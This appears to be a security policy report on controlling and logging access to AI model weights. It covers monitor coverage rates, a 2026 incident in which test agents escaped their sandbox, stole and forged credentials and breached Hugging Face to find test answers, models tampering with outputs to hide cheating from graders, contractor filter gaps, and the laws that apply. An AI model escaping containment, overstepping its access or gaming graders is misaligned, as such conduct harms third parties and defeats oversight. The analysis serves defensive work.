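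If each of the run's 1,000 workers makes ten storage requests a second for training data, logging every request produces 864 million records a day. At one kilobyte per record, that is 864 gigabytes, slightly more than a copy of the 810-gigabyte model. A company could record every read of weights in full and summarise dataset reads by worker and minute. The summaries would still show an investigator that one worker had read ten times as much as other workers, but not which documents it had read.

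Reviewing the records is harder than storing them. ai.rud.is lists how much of its internal AI traffic Anthropic's monitors checked as of its August 2026 report:

| Internal traffic | Share checked | What the monitor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | All | Output only |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and tool use | 5% | Output only |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | 25% | Input and output |
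| Other traffic with tool use | 0.2% | Input and output |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | Input and output |

A monitor that samples 0.2 percent of requests has a one in 500 chance of checking an agent's only harmful request. If the agent makes 100, the chance that the monitor checks at least one is about 18 percent. Sampling can therefore detect repeated harmful requests but is likely to miss a single theft. People and agents read weights rarely enough that a company can check every read.

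Few of the monitored cases reach a person. In February 2026, Anthropic's monitor of coding agents flagged about 10,000 actions a week, and a researcher read summaries and about 20 full transcripts. By August, about 50 cases a week went to manual review. The February monitor caught 91 percent of 187 synthetic attacks and did better on two smaller, simpler sets. A second model discards false alarms before a person sees them, but Anthropic hadn't tested it, so the share of real attacks that would have reached the researcher is unknown.

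An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The August report also acknowledged that monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" on clusters with very sensitive resources (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said that the company had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models.

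### How long to keep records

Companies often discover thefts late, and short log retention helps a thief who works slowly. Someone who copies 1 percent of a checkpoint each week needs almost two years to get all of it, and a 30-day log would never contain more than five of those reads. The company could keep records of grants, approvals and reads of weights for several years at almost no cost, and delete bulky dataset records sooner, subject to any legal minimum. It should also keep a running total of what each person has read, which remains useful after the individual records are deleted.

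Long retention is harder to justify when the records contain customers' data. Anthropic's *Previous goals* explains that many of its customers have "zero data retention" agreements, and that giving these to everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. Anthropic is now moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a stolen account or key against the customer it belonged to, and caught several of them only by comparing many requests over time.

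### Secrets and private data in the log

A recording of Ben's session may contain a password he typed, a customer's prompt that appeared in an error message, or part of the model. Anyone who can read the recording can then see these without a grant. Kubernetes' example policy avoids some of this by logging who accessed a stored secret and when, but not its contents. Kubernetes also has an audit level that logs whole requests and responses, but GoLinuxCloud's *Kubernetes Audit Logging with Policy Examples* warns that using it for secrets or token checks can put working credentials in the log.

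The order of the rules also matters, because Kubernetes applies the first one that matches. If a broad rule that saves everything comes before the narrow rule for secrets, the narrow rule has no effect. A system can record a token's hash to identify the token without storing it.

The company can encrypt each session recording, require a second person's approval to open it, and log who watched it. Routine reviewers would see only the commands and file names.

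A complete record of researchers' commands would show when they work, how often they make mistakes and which ideas they abandon, and managers may be tempted to use it to judge performance. Researchers who expect this may move work to places the company doesn't monitor, which would leave investigators with less evidence. A company should tell staff what it records and limit searches to security purposes. It can also record access to weights in much more detail than ordinary messages or document drafts. The central log still needs strong protection because it describes what every research team is trying, which a competitor might want as much as the code.

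Privacy exceptions can leave the most sensitive work unmonitored. In February, a fairly small minority of Anthropic's employees had opted out of coding-agent monitoring, in some cases because they worked with user data that the monitor couldn't yet protect adequately. A separate monitor that runs where the data is and sends out only its alerts might be better for such work.

### Patterns that merit an alert

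Most useful alerts come from comparing two records that ought to agree.

| Pattern | Possible attack | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A credential arrives from a machine other than the one it was issued to | Someone copied it from the workload | A proxy made the request for the job |
| The store accepts a token that the issuer has no record of issuing | A thief has the signing key | The issuer's records are late |
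| A job's identity appears after the job has ended | Someone reused its name | Slow clean-up |
| A person reads far more than the task requires | Theft under a genuine grant | A badly written diagnostic tool |
| Someone loosens a rule and soon afterwards uses the new access | An insider is approving their own access | An urgent repair |
| One identity is refused access to many different objects | An intruder is looking for what it can open | A job with the wrong configuration |

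The first pattern warrants an immediate automatic response. In the trail above, credential K-41 belongs to `gpu-0417`, so the store can reject it when it comes from anywhere else and alert the security team.

The second pattern is one of the few ways to notice forged tokens. The comparison should use a hash of the whole token, since a forger could copy a genuine token's ID. A company that uses five-minute tokens also has to compare the logs within minutes to stop the theft rather than just discover it.

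New behaviour is weaker evidence. Detection.FYI's *AWS STS Role Chaining* describes a rule that alerts the first time one role assumes another. An intruder can chain roles to gain privileges, or to keep access by getting a fresh one-hour token each time. But companies also chain roles on purpose, and the guidance with the rule is to check for that first. On a research cluster, where teams start new kinds of work every week, alerts on anything new would soon exhaust the people who read them. The first use of a role that can read weights seems rare enough to justify an alert.

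### Anthropic's goal of recording everything critical

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic plans to keep central records that AI can search, with the goal of moving towards an "eyes on everything" state. The records are meant to expose insiders, help prevent theft and sabotage, and make sure nobody has manipulated a model's training.

The goal, due by 1 January 2027, was still open in the version of 19 October 2026, its wording and date unchanged since Anthropic published it in May. The October update reported that Anthropic now signs all its internal token traffic (the text going into and out of its models) and has a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. This work could help an investigator establish which model took an action. The signing has already caught one harmless fault.

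Anthropic's progress toward its public goal is hard to judge because the goal doesn't define "critical" or include a measure of coverage. The gaps in August suggest a lot of work remained, though the expansion later that month probably closed some of them. A narrow definition of "critical" could let Anthropic meet the goal while leaving out the experimental work where an unlogged agent deleted those jobs.

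An AI that searches all these records would be a workload with unusually broad access. It would also read text that attackers can write, such as file names and commands, where they could hide instructions to ignore a theft. It should therefore be able to read records and raise alerts, but not to delete records, close cases or change the rules that decide which cases a person sees.

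## How credentials and access controls failed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models running as AI agents in a security test left their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. They were looking for the test's answers. The models relied heavily on credentials, including some that strangers had left in public and others that the models took from one system and used on the next.

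The activity that Hugging Face traced ran from 9 to 13 July. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests in its research systems, and staff connected that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July.

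The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and its report doesn't describe any theft of its own model weights.

### Credentials that anyone could find

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset, all still valid and with write access to the platform. Agents in other OpenAI workloads had already used exposed Hugging Face tokens in May, one on 13 May and six on 26 May. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted four affected accounts at four services run by other companies.

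Shorter credential lifetimes would have helped most here, because exposed credentials often work for years. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports that 64 percent of the valid secrets it first found in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

Read-only tokens would have stopped the agents from uploading files through those accounts, though the agents might have opened their own. Attestation is hard to apply because Hugging Face doesn't control its users' machines. Tokens bound to a private key would be more practical.

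### Shared and long-lived credentials

OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. In May, agents began using the credential to leave notes for one another there, which required no exploit. In late June, agents used the same credential and a flaw in Artifactory to become administrators of the service.

A job that only downloads packages doesn't need to store files, so narrower permissions would have prevented the first notes. With separate identities, OpenAI could have seen which jobs were writing them and cut off only those jobs. Shorter credential lifetimes would have done little, since the agents were inside the workloads and would have received each replacement credential. Stronger attestation wouldn't have helped much either, because these were genuine workloads that OpenAI had started and they would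 have passed.

On 9 July, Artifactory issued tokens valid for a year to callers who hadn't logged in. The agents' later attempts to gain administrator rights by this route failed. Refusing tokens to anonymous callers is a better remedy than shortening the tokens' lifetime. Even a five-minute limit would have changed little, because a caller could have requested another token.

A network key at Hugging Face is a better example of a credential that lasted too long. Agents took it on 11 July and used it almost 27 hours later to connect an outside machine to the company's private network. A one-hour key would have expired by then. This connection is also the incident's clearest case for attestation, which would have let the network refuse a machine that Hugging Face hadn't approved, even one with a valid key.

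### Accounts and keys that opened too much

At Hugging Face, a compromised worker that processed files from the public had a service account that could read a secret belonging to the company's access-management tool for Kubernetes. An agent used that secret to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations and obtain administrator-equivalent access to read a cluster's inventory.

Narrower permissions would have helped, because a worker that reads datasets doesn't need access to that secret. Credential expiry wouldn't have helped much while the agent remained on the worker. Attestation would have passed, because the request did come from a real worker.

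OpenAI's systems had a similar weakness. On 19 July, agents used stolen cloud credentials to list and read 956 secrets from a central secret store. They included keys for Artifactory and credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring sensors. If each identity had been able to read only the secrets its work required, the stolen credentials would have exposed far fewer.

At both companies, agents also obtained signing material, which let them make tokens that the receiving systems accepted. On 12 July, they used a forged Hugging Face token to download a 731-megabyte private file. On 13 July, they stole Artifactory's signing key at OpenAI and made themselves an administrator token. Six days later, agents running a different model found the key among files left over from the first theft, and it still worked.

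Shorter token lifetimes and stricter attestation would not have helped, because forged tokens bypass both. A separate signer could have kept the agents from copying the signing key. Replacing the key after 13 July would have made the copy useless, but OpenAI hadn't yet discovered the theft.

### How fast the agents moved

The times in OpenAI's report make it possible to compare the agents' pace with ordinary token lifetimes.

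| Interval | Length | Would a one-hour credential have lasted? |
|---|---|---|
| From finding an exposed storage-service credential to its first confirmed use, 9 July | 45 minutes | Possibly, if it was new |
| From first running commands on one Hugging Face worker to administrative access across several clusters, 11–12 July | Under 13 hours | Only with renewal |
| From taking the network key to using it, 11–12 July | 26 hours 41 minutes | No |
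| From stealing OpenAI's signing key to its reuse, 13–19 July | About six days | No, but the key could make new tokens |
| From OpenAI's alert to staff starting to stop the test, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes | Only with renewal |

An hour is a common default, but a single 12-hour AWS session could have covered almost the whole escalation at Hugging Face.

Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over nearly 108 hours, an average of 163 an hour. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. At that day's rate, agents could take about 320 actions before a one-hour token expired, or about 27 before a five-minute token did.

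SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that AI involvement doesn't change the remedy: least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine identities. This seems right about least privilege. Short lifetimes still protect against misuse of old, forgotten credentials, but they are less useful against an attacker that can use a fresh one within minutes.

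The agents acted much faster than OpenAI detected them. OpenAI received the first alert, about suspicious network activity, on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to the security test, and on-call staff told them they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, responders followed a second alert to an unauthorized account and an administrator-level compromise of Artifactory. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but security tests resumed on 7 July. On 19 July, the agents read the 956 secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the third alert.

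### The records behind the reconstruction

Hugging Face detected the intrusion by correlating security signals that language models had sorted from routine noise. To reconstruct it in detail, investigators combined the company's records with the agent's own logs. In a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company explains that it recovered these logs from an outside code sandbox the agent had used. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) reports that investigators recovered 17,613 actions, in about 6,280 groups. The agent may have taken more actions that were not recovered.

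The investigators were fortunate that the agents left those logs behind. If the agents had erased the sandbox, Hugging Face would have had to rely much more on its own systems, which could show what a credential opened but perhaps not why the agent wanted it.

A smaller set of evidence was public. SC Media's sponsored article *Dead drops in public* describes two Hugging Face repositories that the agent used for storage. Researchers catalogued 544 objects there and retrieved 510. The upload times span eight hours and 36 minutes on 11 and 12 July and provide a separate record of part of the escalation.

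Stolen credentials connected OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from an outside account and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also seen the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its own investigation.

Logs that the agents couldn't alter also mattered. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that graders and monitors read.

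Commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own machines to examine the evidence. This also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

### Comparisons within the incident

Nobody has observed the same intrusion against a system with one-hour tokens or accounts with narrower permissions, so any estimate of how much these controls would have reduced the damage is an inference from how they work. Without the access-management secret, the agents might have failed, or they might have spent another day finding a different route.

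Some comparisons within the incident are better evidence. One agent obtained temporary credentials for a Hugging Face machine. They let it read details of that machine and its pod, but Kubernetes refused its attempts to list other resources or read stored secrets. The access-management credential gave access to much more. Both kinds of credential came from compromised workers in the same company's production systems. The difference therefore supports narrow permissions, although other agents got further by other means.

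The evidence for removing shared credentials is less encouraging. OpenAI took the shared Artifactory credential out of new workloads when it rebuilt the service on 5 and 6 July, but agents reached the internet again through a different weakness within 47 hours of the rebuilt service coming online. Removing the credential was sensible, but it wasn't enough to contain these models.

Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) treats the escalation at Hugging Face mainly as an identity failure. Delinea, which sells access-management products, points out that the agents did not have to defeat an authentication control to read any of the credentials. But the agents first had to run code on Hugging Face's workers, which they did by exploiting flaws in how the company processed datasets. Fixing those flaws might have stopped the intrusion before the agents found any production credentials.

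OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. A company can test such a claim by running the monitor over old records, but OpenAI improved its search for this behaviour with hindsight. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June responders had an alert but let the test continue.

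One intrusion can prove that a weakness is exploitable, and these records show how long several of the stolen credentials stayed useful. They can't establish how often such attacks succeed elsewhere, because an agent that gives up when a narrow permission blocks it is unlikely to appear in a public report.

### Remedies made and promised

OpenAI lists its longer-term remedies under the heading "Changes made", but describes many of them as work in progress. The table separates the unfinished remedies from the completed ones.

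| Area | Done | Under way or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials at Hugging Face | Revoked and replaced | Precautionary replacement of other secrets, begun by 16 July |
| Hugging Face's clusters | Compromised machines rebuilt; stricter rules on what may run | A wider review of security policies with outside specialists |
| OpenAI's package service | Shared credential removed from new workloads; service later removed from the research container environment | Isolation, restriction or replacement of other supporting services |
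| Accounts the agents created at OpenAI | 22 administrator accounts removed | None listed |
| Weights of the main model involved | Moved to restricted storage; copies removed from their original research locations | Replacement of encryption keys, begun |
| Identity monitoring at OpenAI | Existing alerts, which caught the activity on 19 July | A common baseline across research environments |
| Stopping dangerous tests at OpenAI | The test involved blocked by 20 July | Company-wide tools to stop tests by type, agent or task |

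The common baseline should cover identity systems, networks and the services that control clusters. This could make activity like that of 19 July easier to recognise wherever it occurs. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its reasoning monitors finding concerning activity. If the staff who receive a severe alert can't rule out danger within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. Together, these steps should take at most an hour, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July.

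Reduced standing privilege is harder to verify. In its August announcement about pacing its model development, OpenAI lists it among changes already made, but the plan in the technical report doesn't mention it and focuses on network restrictions, isolation, testing and monitoring.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the models' behaviour without payment from OpenAI. Its independent review did not cover the company's investigation or planned remedies, so it doesn't resolve the uncertainty about OpenAI's progress. Hugging Face's progress is also uncertain, because the company disclosed that it had started the wider replacement of secrets but not how much remained.

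### Anthropic's contractor platforms

The main access failure described in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report involved people who were supposed to have access. According to The Next Web, the setting that turned off biology filters and their logging on Anthropic's contractor platforms applied to about 50,000 people, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

Those people couldn't read the weights, but they had access to a less restricted version of the service than Anthropic intended, and outside vendors had vetted them. Many vendors' screening couldn't have stopped even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026.

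Short-lived credentials wouldn't have fixed this because the permission itself was wrong, so every contractor could have logged in properly each morning and still received the unfiltered model. Reserving the setting for named internal workloads would have kept it from contractors, as would a test that sent a request from a contractor's account and checked that the filter blocked it.

Anthropic's February risk report hadn't treated the contractor platforms as a source of risk. After finding the gap, Anthropic concluded that other similar problems were more likely to exist. This inference is reasonable, because a company can't review access through a platform it has left out of its threat model.

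The second failure involved an actual credential. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, which they used outside their assigned work. This route remained open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking biology filters.

Anthropic learned of this in April from an outside tip, contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Almost all of the two-week exposure came before Anthropic knew about it, so faster revocation would have made little difference. The contractors took no weights, reached no customer data and didn't breach Anthropic's core networks.

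A key that expired hourly would have helped only if the contractors couldn't use the same flaw to get another. Narrower permissions look more useful, because copying the key would have gained the contractors little if it had worked only from the labelling platform and only for the model each was supposed to rate. An alert on the first request for Mythos Preview from a labelling account might also have revealed the problem before the tip did.

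## What laws, standards and company frameworks require

The American and EU laws written for frontier AI developers require them, in general terms, to secure model weights and describe how they do it, but don't mention short-lived credentials, second approvers or records of who read the weights. More detailed controls appear in government standards, which bind few AI developers, and in companies' own frameworks.

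| Instrument | Access control | Access logs | Who checks | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "Cybersecurity practices" for unreleased weights | Nothing specific | Attorney General, through a lawsuit | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, described "in detail" | Nothing specific | A new state office; Attorney General | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as California | Nothing specific | Independent auditor; Attorney General | January 2028 for the framework and audit |
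| EU AI Act | "Adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Nothing specific | The EU's AI Office | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | A list of measures, which a company may replace with equivalents | Records of serious incidents | The AI Office | As for the Act |

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Each must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

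The clause covers "internal or external parties", so a framework that ignored employees would be incomplete. But the law sets no minimum, and a short paragraph about least privilege might satisfy it.

A developer must also comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. A company that gives two-day access grants is therefore breaking the law if it promised two-hour ones, but not if it made no promise about grants.

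The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same clause on weights, but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules, including further reporting requirements, and could perhaps ask how many people have standing access to weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million.

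The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's wording on model weights and adds an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in the United States according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result.

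None of the three laws defines "unreleased". The word most naturally covers any weights that the public can't download, but a developer could argue that a model is released once customers can use it through an API. Early checkpoints may also fall outside the clause, because a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A checkpoint from halfway through a run planned for 1.5 × 10^26 operations is still below that threshold. The clause doesn't cover training data.

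The state laws don't require developers to keep access logs for any particular period either. Illinois requires developers to keep each full audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. All three states require developers to keep information they redact from published documents for five years, but this doesn't cover access records that the company never put in such a document.

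### Whether a theft of weights must be reported

All three states define a critical safety incident to include unauthorized access to model weights, or their modification or theft, only when it "results in death or bodily injury". If a thief copies a frontier model and nobody is hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the theft unless it meets another part of the definition.

| Instrument | Is the theft reportable if nobody is hurt? | Deadline for a reportable theft |
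|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Usually not | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Usually not | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Usually not | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Anthropic's proposal for US law | Yes | 15 days |

The injury condition makes the state deadlines much less useful. The harm from stolen weights may come months after the theft, when someone uses the model in an attack and it is too late for a report to help officials find the copy. The developer may also never learn that its model was involved. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, but this deadline also applies only to a critical safety incident.

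The whistleblower section of California's law uses a wider definition, which also covers access to weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property". This protects more employees who report problems, but it doesn't oblige the company to report the theft.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" among serious breaches, which covers theft by people and by the model. The provision applies to incidents that the model's involvement "led to", and this does not clearly describe an ordinary theft by people. However, a developer would have a weak case for leaving out such a theft, because the code names exfiltration explicitly.

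The code also covers cyberattacks that involve a developer's model. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI's staff linked their agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. If the code covered the models in that test, the first report was due by 25 July. California's law would have required a report only if the incident fell under another heading, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and that report would have been due by 4 August.

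Anthropic (2026) has proposed a US federal law that would drop the injury condition for theft of weights and for malicious changes to them. It would also require companies to run a security programme that protects against insiders and to give a government agency detailed documents on request. The law would bind Anthropic itself, which makes the proposal more credible, but the proposed 15-day deadline is three times as long as the EU's.

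An engineer who reads a checkpoint without permission but copies nothing would probably not trigger a report under any of these rules. Such access may be an early sign of attempted theft, and only the company's own logs are likely to reveal it.

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and leaves the details to a voluntary code. Companies can also prove compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

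Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop. They must protect their models throughout development and use, until they publish the weights or securely delete them. This end point is clearer than the states' term "unreleased". A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public.

The code's security appendix is the most specific of the legal texts on access. Its measures include authorizing only the people and software that need to reach the weights, requiring multi-factor authentication, and reviewing that access at least every six months. It also calls for an internal register of everywhere the weights are stored. A company can replace a measure if it explains to the AI Office how the alternative achieves the same objective.

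METR's example company framework, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), draws mainly on the code. Its protections for unreleased weights include encryption and limits on unmonitored internal access. A company that adopted those limits would need to monitor approved users as well as check that they were approved.

The code requires companies to keep information about serious incidents for at least five years. It doesn't set a similar period for ordinary access records, so a company might delete the records of a theft before discovering it. A separate rule requires companies to keep documents about a model's design, testing and safety measures for ten years, but it doesn't list security measures. Companies must still be able to give the AI Office evidence of their wider risk-management processes.

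By the time a company puts a model on the market, it must normally give the AI Office a report that describes its security measures and how they align with guidance such as RAND's. The company can redact this report only if national security law requires it. The report must include any available reports from outside security reviewers. A company that used no outside evaluator to test its model must explain why, but the reporting rules don't require it to explain why it had no outside security review.

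### NIST's controls

The US standards agency NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Federal agencies must use it for their own systems, and it can bind a private company through a government contract. A companion document, SP 800-53B, selects controls for systems with low, moderate and high potential impact.

| Control | What it requires | Impact levels that include it |
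|---|---|---|
| AC-2(2) | Automatic removal or disabling of temporary and emergency accounts after a set time | Moderate, high |
| AC-3(2) | Two people's authorization for actions the organisation chooses | None |
| AC-6 | Least privilege for users and for processes acting on their behalf | Moderate, high |
| AC-6(9) | A log of the use of privileged functions | Moderate, high |
| AU-3 | Audit records that identify the event, time, place, source, outcome and people or things involved | All |
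| AU-9 | Protection of audit records against unauthorized access, changes and deletion | All |
| AU-11 | Retention of audit records for a period the organisation chooses | All |
| IA-9 | Authentication of services before they communicate | None |

The catalogue contains most of the controls an AI developer needs, but a company would have to add two-party authorization and IA-9, the control closest to workload identity, because the standard selection for a high-impact system requires neither. The selection is also weak on audit-log retention, because AU-11 lets the organisation choose the period, even one as short as 30 days.

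NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI. In August 2025 it proposed sets of controls for several uses, including AI agents and the work of AI developers. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identifying agents, authorizing them and recording what they do. These projects could extend the general rule about services to cover an agent acting on Ana's behalf, but neither imposed a duty on AI companies.

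### Other government guidance and RAND's levels

In April 2024, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. It recommends strict access controls, phishing-resistant login for administrators, logging a system's inputs and outputs, and storing model weights in a separate, highly restricted part of the network. The guidance is mainly for organisations that run AI systems built by others. It is advice, so nobody checks whether an AI developer follows it.

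RAND's security levels are also voluntary unless a company or contract adopts them. SL1 requires coarse access roles. At SL4 and SL5, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret them, decryption keys must never leave an isolated environment. RAND's 2024 report also recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few access-controlled, monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access.

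A separate RAND list of controls for storing and using model weights recommends restricting access by role and privilege, keeping weights off local devices, and separating the systems that process weights from the rest of the network. None of its weight-specific controls requires time-limited access, a second person's approval, or access logs. The list also recommends regular backups, which help a company recover from damage but create more copies that could be stolen.

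### What the companies promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which include two-party authorization, but warns that "specifics may change". It also plans to "comprehensively gather, centralize, and maintain" records of all critical AI development. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets rather than "hard commitments".

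The policy also recommends stricter security for the whole industry once AI can greatly speed up AI research. Developers should then be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious insider with the highest access, including the chief executive, couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's working threshold for that speedup is a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting the recommendation alone, because it thinks a developer that held back could fall behind less careful rivals.

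The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for access restrictions, monitoring and regular outside audits for models that reach its "High" capability level. It covers these measures in much more general terms than OpenAI's description of AccessManager does.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 bases its recommendations on RAND's security levels. It recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for some dangerous capabilities, rising to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. The company can choose its own controls as long as they roughly meet the recommended level.

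Few outsiders can check any of this. Anthropic plans to have independent experts review its risk reports. They could challenge a claim about access, but reviewing a report is different from inspecting the systems. Anthropic's policy leaves legal requirements to "separate compliance frameworks", so California can't necessarily enforce a promise in the policy as part of the company's legal framework. California can still penalise materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

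### Specific controls or an outcome

A commitment to a specific control, such as "a second person must approve every grant", is easy to check because a single unapproved grant breaks it. The company also can't redefine the commitment after an embarrassing discovery, and employees know what they have to build.

But a company can keep such a promise and still gain little security, because an approver might accept every request or an attacker might use a route that doesn't require approval. A detailed public list may also help attackers, and it can hold a company to an old method after a better one appears. For example, a list that required a person to approve every diagnostic command could discourage the company from using a safer proxy that would let Ben run a hash comparison without seeing the weights.

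An outcome commitment, such as Anthropic's aim to be "highly protected" against most attackers, addresses the result people care about and covers attack routes that nobody thought of when writing the policy. Anthropic argues that AI is changing too fast to specify the right protections far in advance, so it prefers that developers make a strong case for safety. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a strong case is.

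It is hard to hold a company to an outcome, as the unresolved dispute over ASL-3 and cloud staff shows. A company that hasn't noticed a theft may also believe it has met its goal.

Under state law, developers can be fined for breaking specific promises, which gives them a reason to prefer vague ones. The EU code reduces this problem by requiring a company to name the attackers it intends to stop, and then either use the listed measures or justify its alternatives. This seems the best of the available designs, although the AI Office still can't tell from a company's description whether access approvals happen.

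### An audit of ten grants

In early 2029, an auditor of a hypothetical AI developer picks ten of the previous year's grants of access to model weights. For each, the auditor wants records of the request and its reason, the approval, the credential's expiry time, the files read, and the removal of access.

| Instrument | Evidence the auditor could demand |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None, because the law creates no auditor; the Attorney General could seek records in a legal case |
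| New York RAISE Act | None at present; the state office could add reporting rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | All five records, if they are "reasonably necessary" to check compliance |
| EU AI Act and code | No right for a private auditor; the AI Office gets a description of the controls and existing outside reviews, and can request more |
| NIST SP 800-53, under a contract | Account and log records for the controls in the contract; approvals by a second person only if the contract adds AC-3(2) |
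| Joint guidance and RAND | None |
| Company frameworks | Whatever the company agrees to show |
| Anthropic's proposed law | No individual records by right for a private evaluator; a government agency could request detailed security documents |

Only Illinois gives an independent auditor a statutory right of access that could cover all five records. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying or taking notes. These restrictions are reasonable for records that describe how to reach the model weights, but they make the auditor's work harder to recheck.

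Suppose an auditor reviews ten access grants and finds that one has no approval and another stayed active for a day after it should have ended. If the company's framework requires a second person to approve every grant and access to end within four hours, the auditor has found two breaches. If the framework commits the company only to protecting weights against most attackers, the same records may not prove any breach, and the company could argue that the auditor didn't need them.

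The records must also still exist when the audit happens. If the company deletes them after 30 days and the auditor picks ten grants at random from the whole year, on average fewer than one will have a complete trail. The deletion wouldn't in itself violate Illinois law. To make the audit useful, the company would have to promise in its framework to keep the records at least until the next audit.

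Ten grants are also a small sample for a company that makes 1,300 a year. If 5 percent of the grants lack an approval, the auditor has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one. If 1 percent do, the chance is about 10 percent, and the auditor would need to check roughly 270 grants to raise that chance to 95 percent. Since the records are small and a program can compare them, the auditor could ask the company to run the check on all 1,300 and then test the program on a few known failures.

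Even a complete check of the grants would miss someone who read the weights without a grant. The auditor should also pick ten reads from the checkpoint store's own log and trace each to a grant or to a rule for a job. A read that traces to neither is more serious than a missing approval, because it means the weights can be reached by a route the access service doesn't control.
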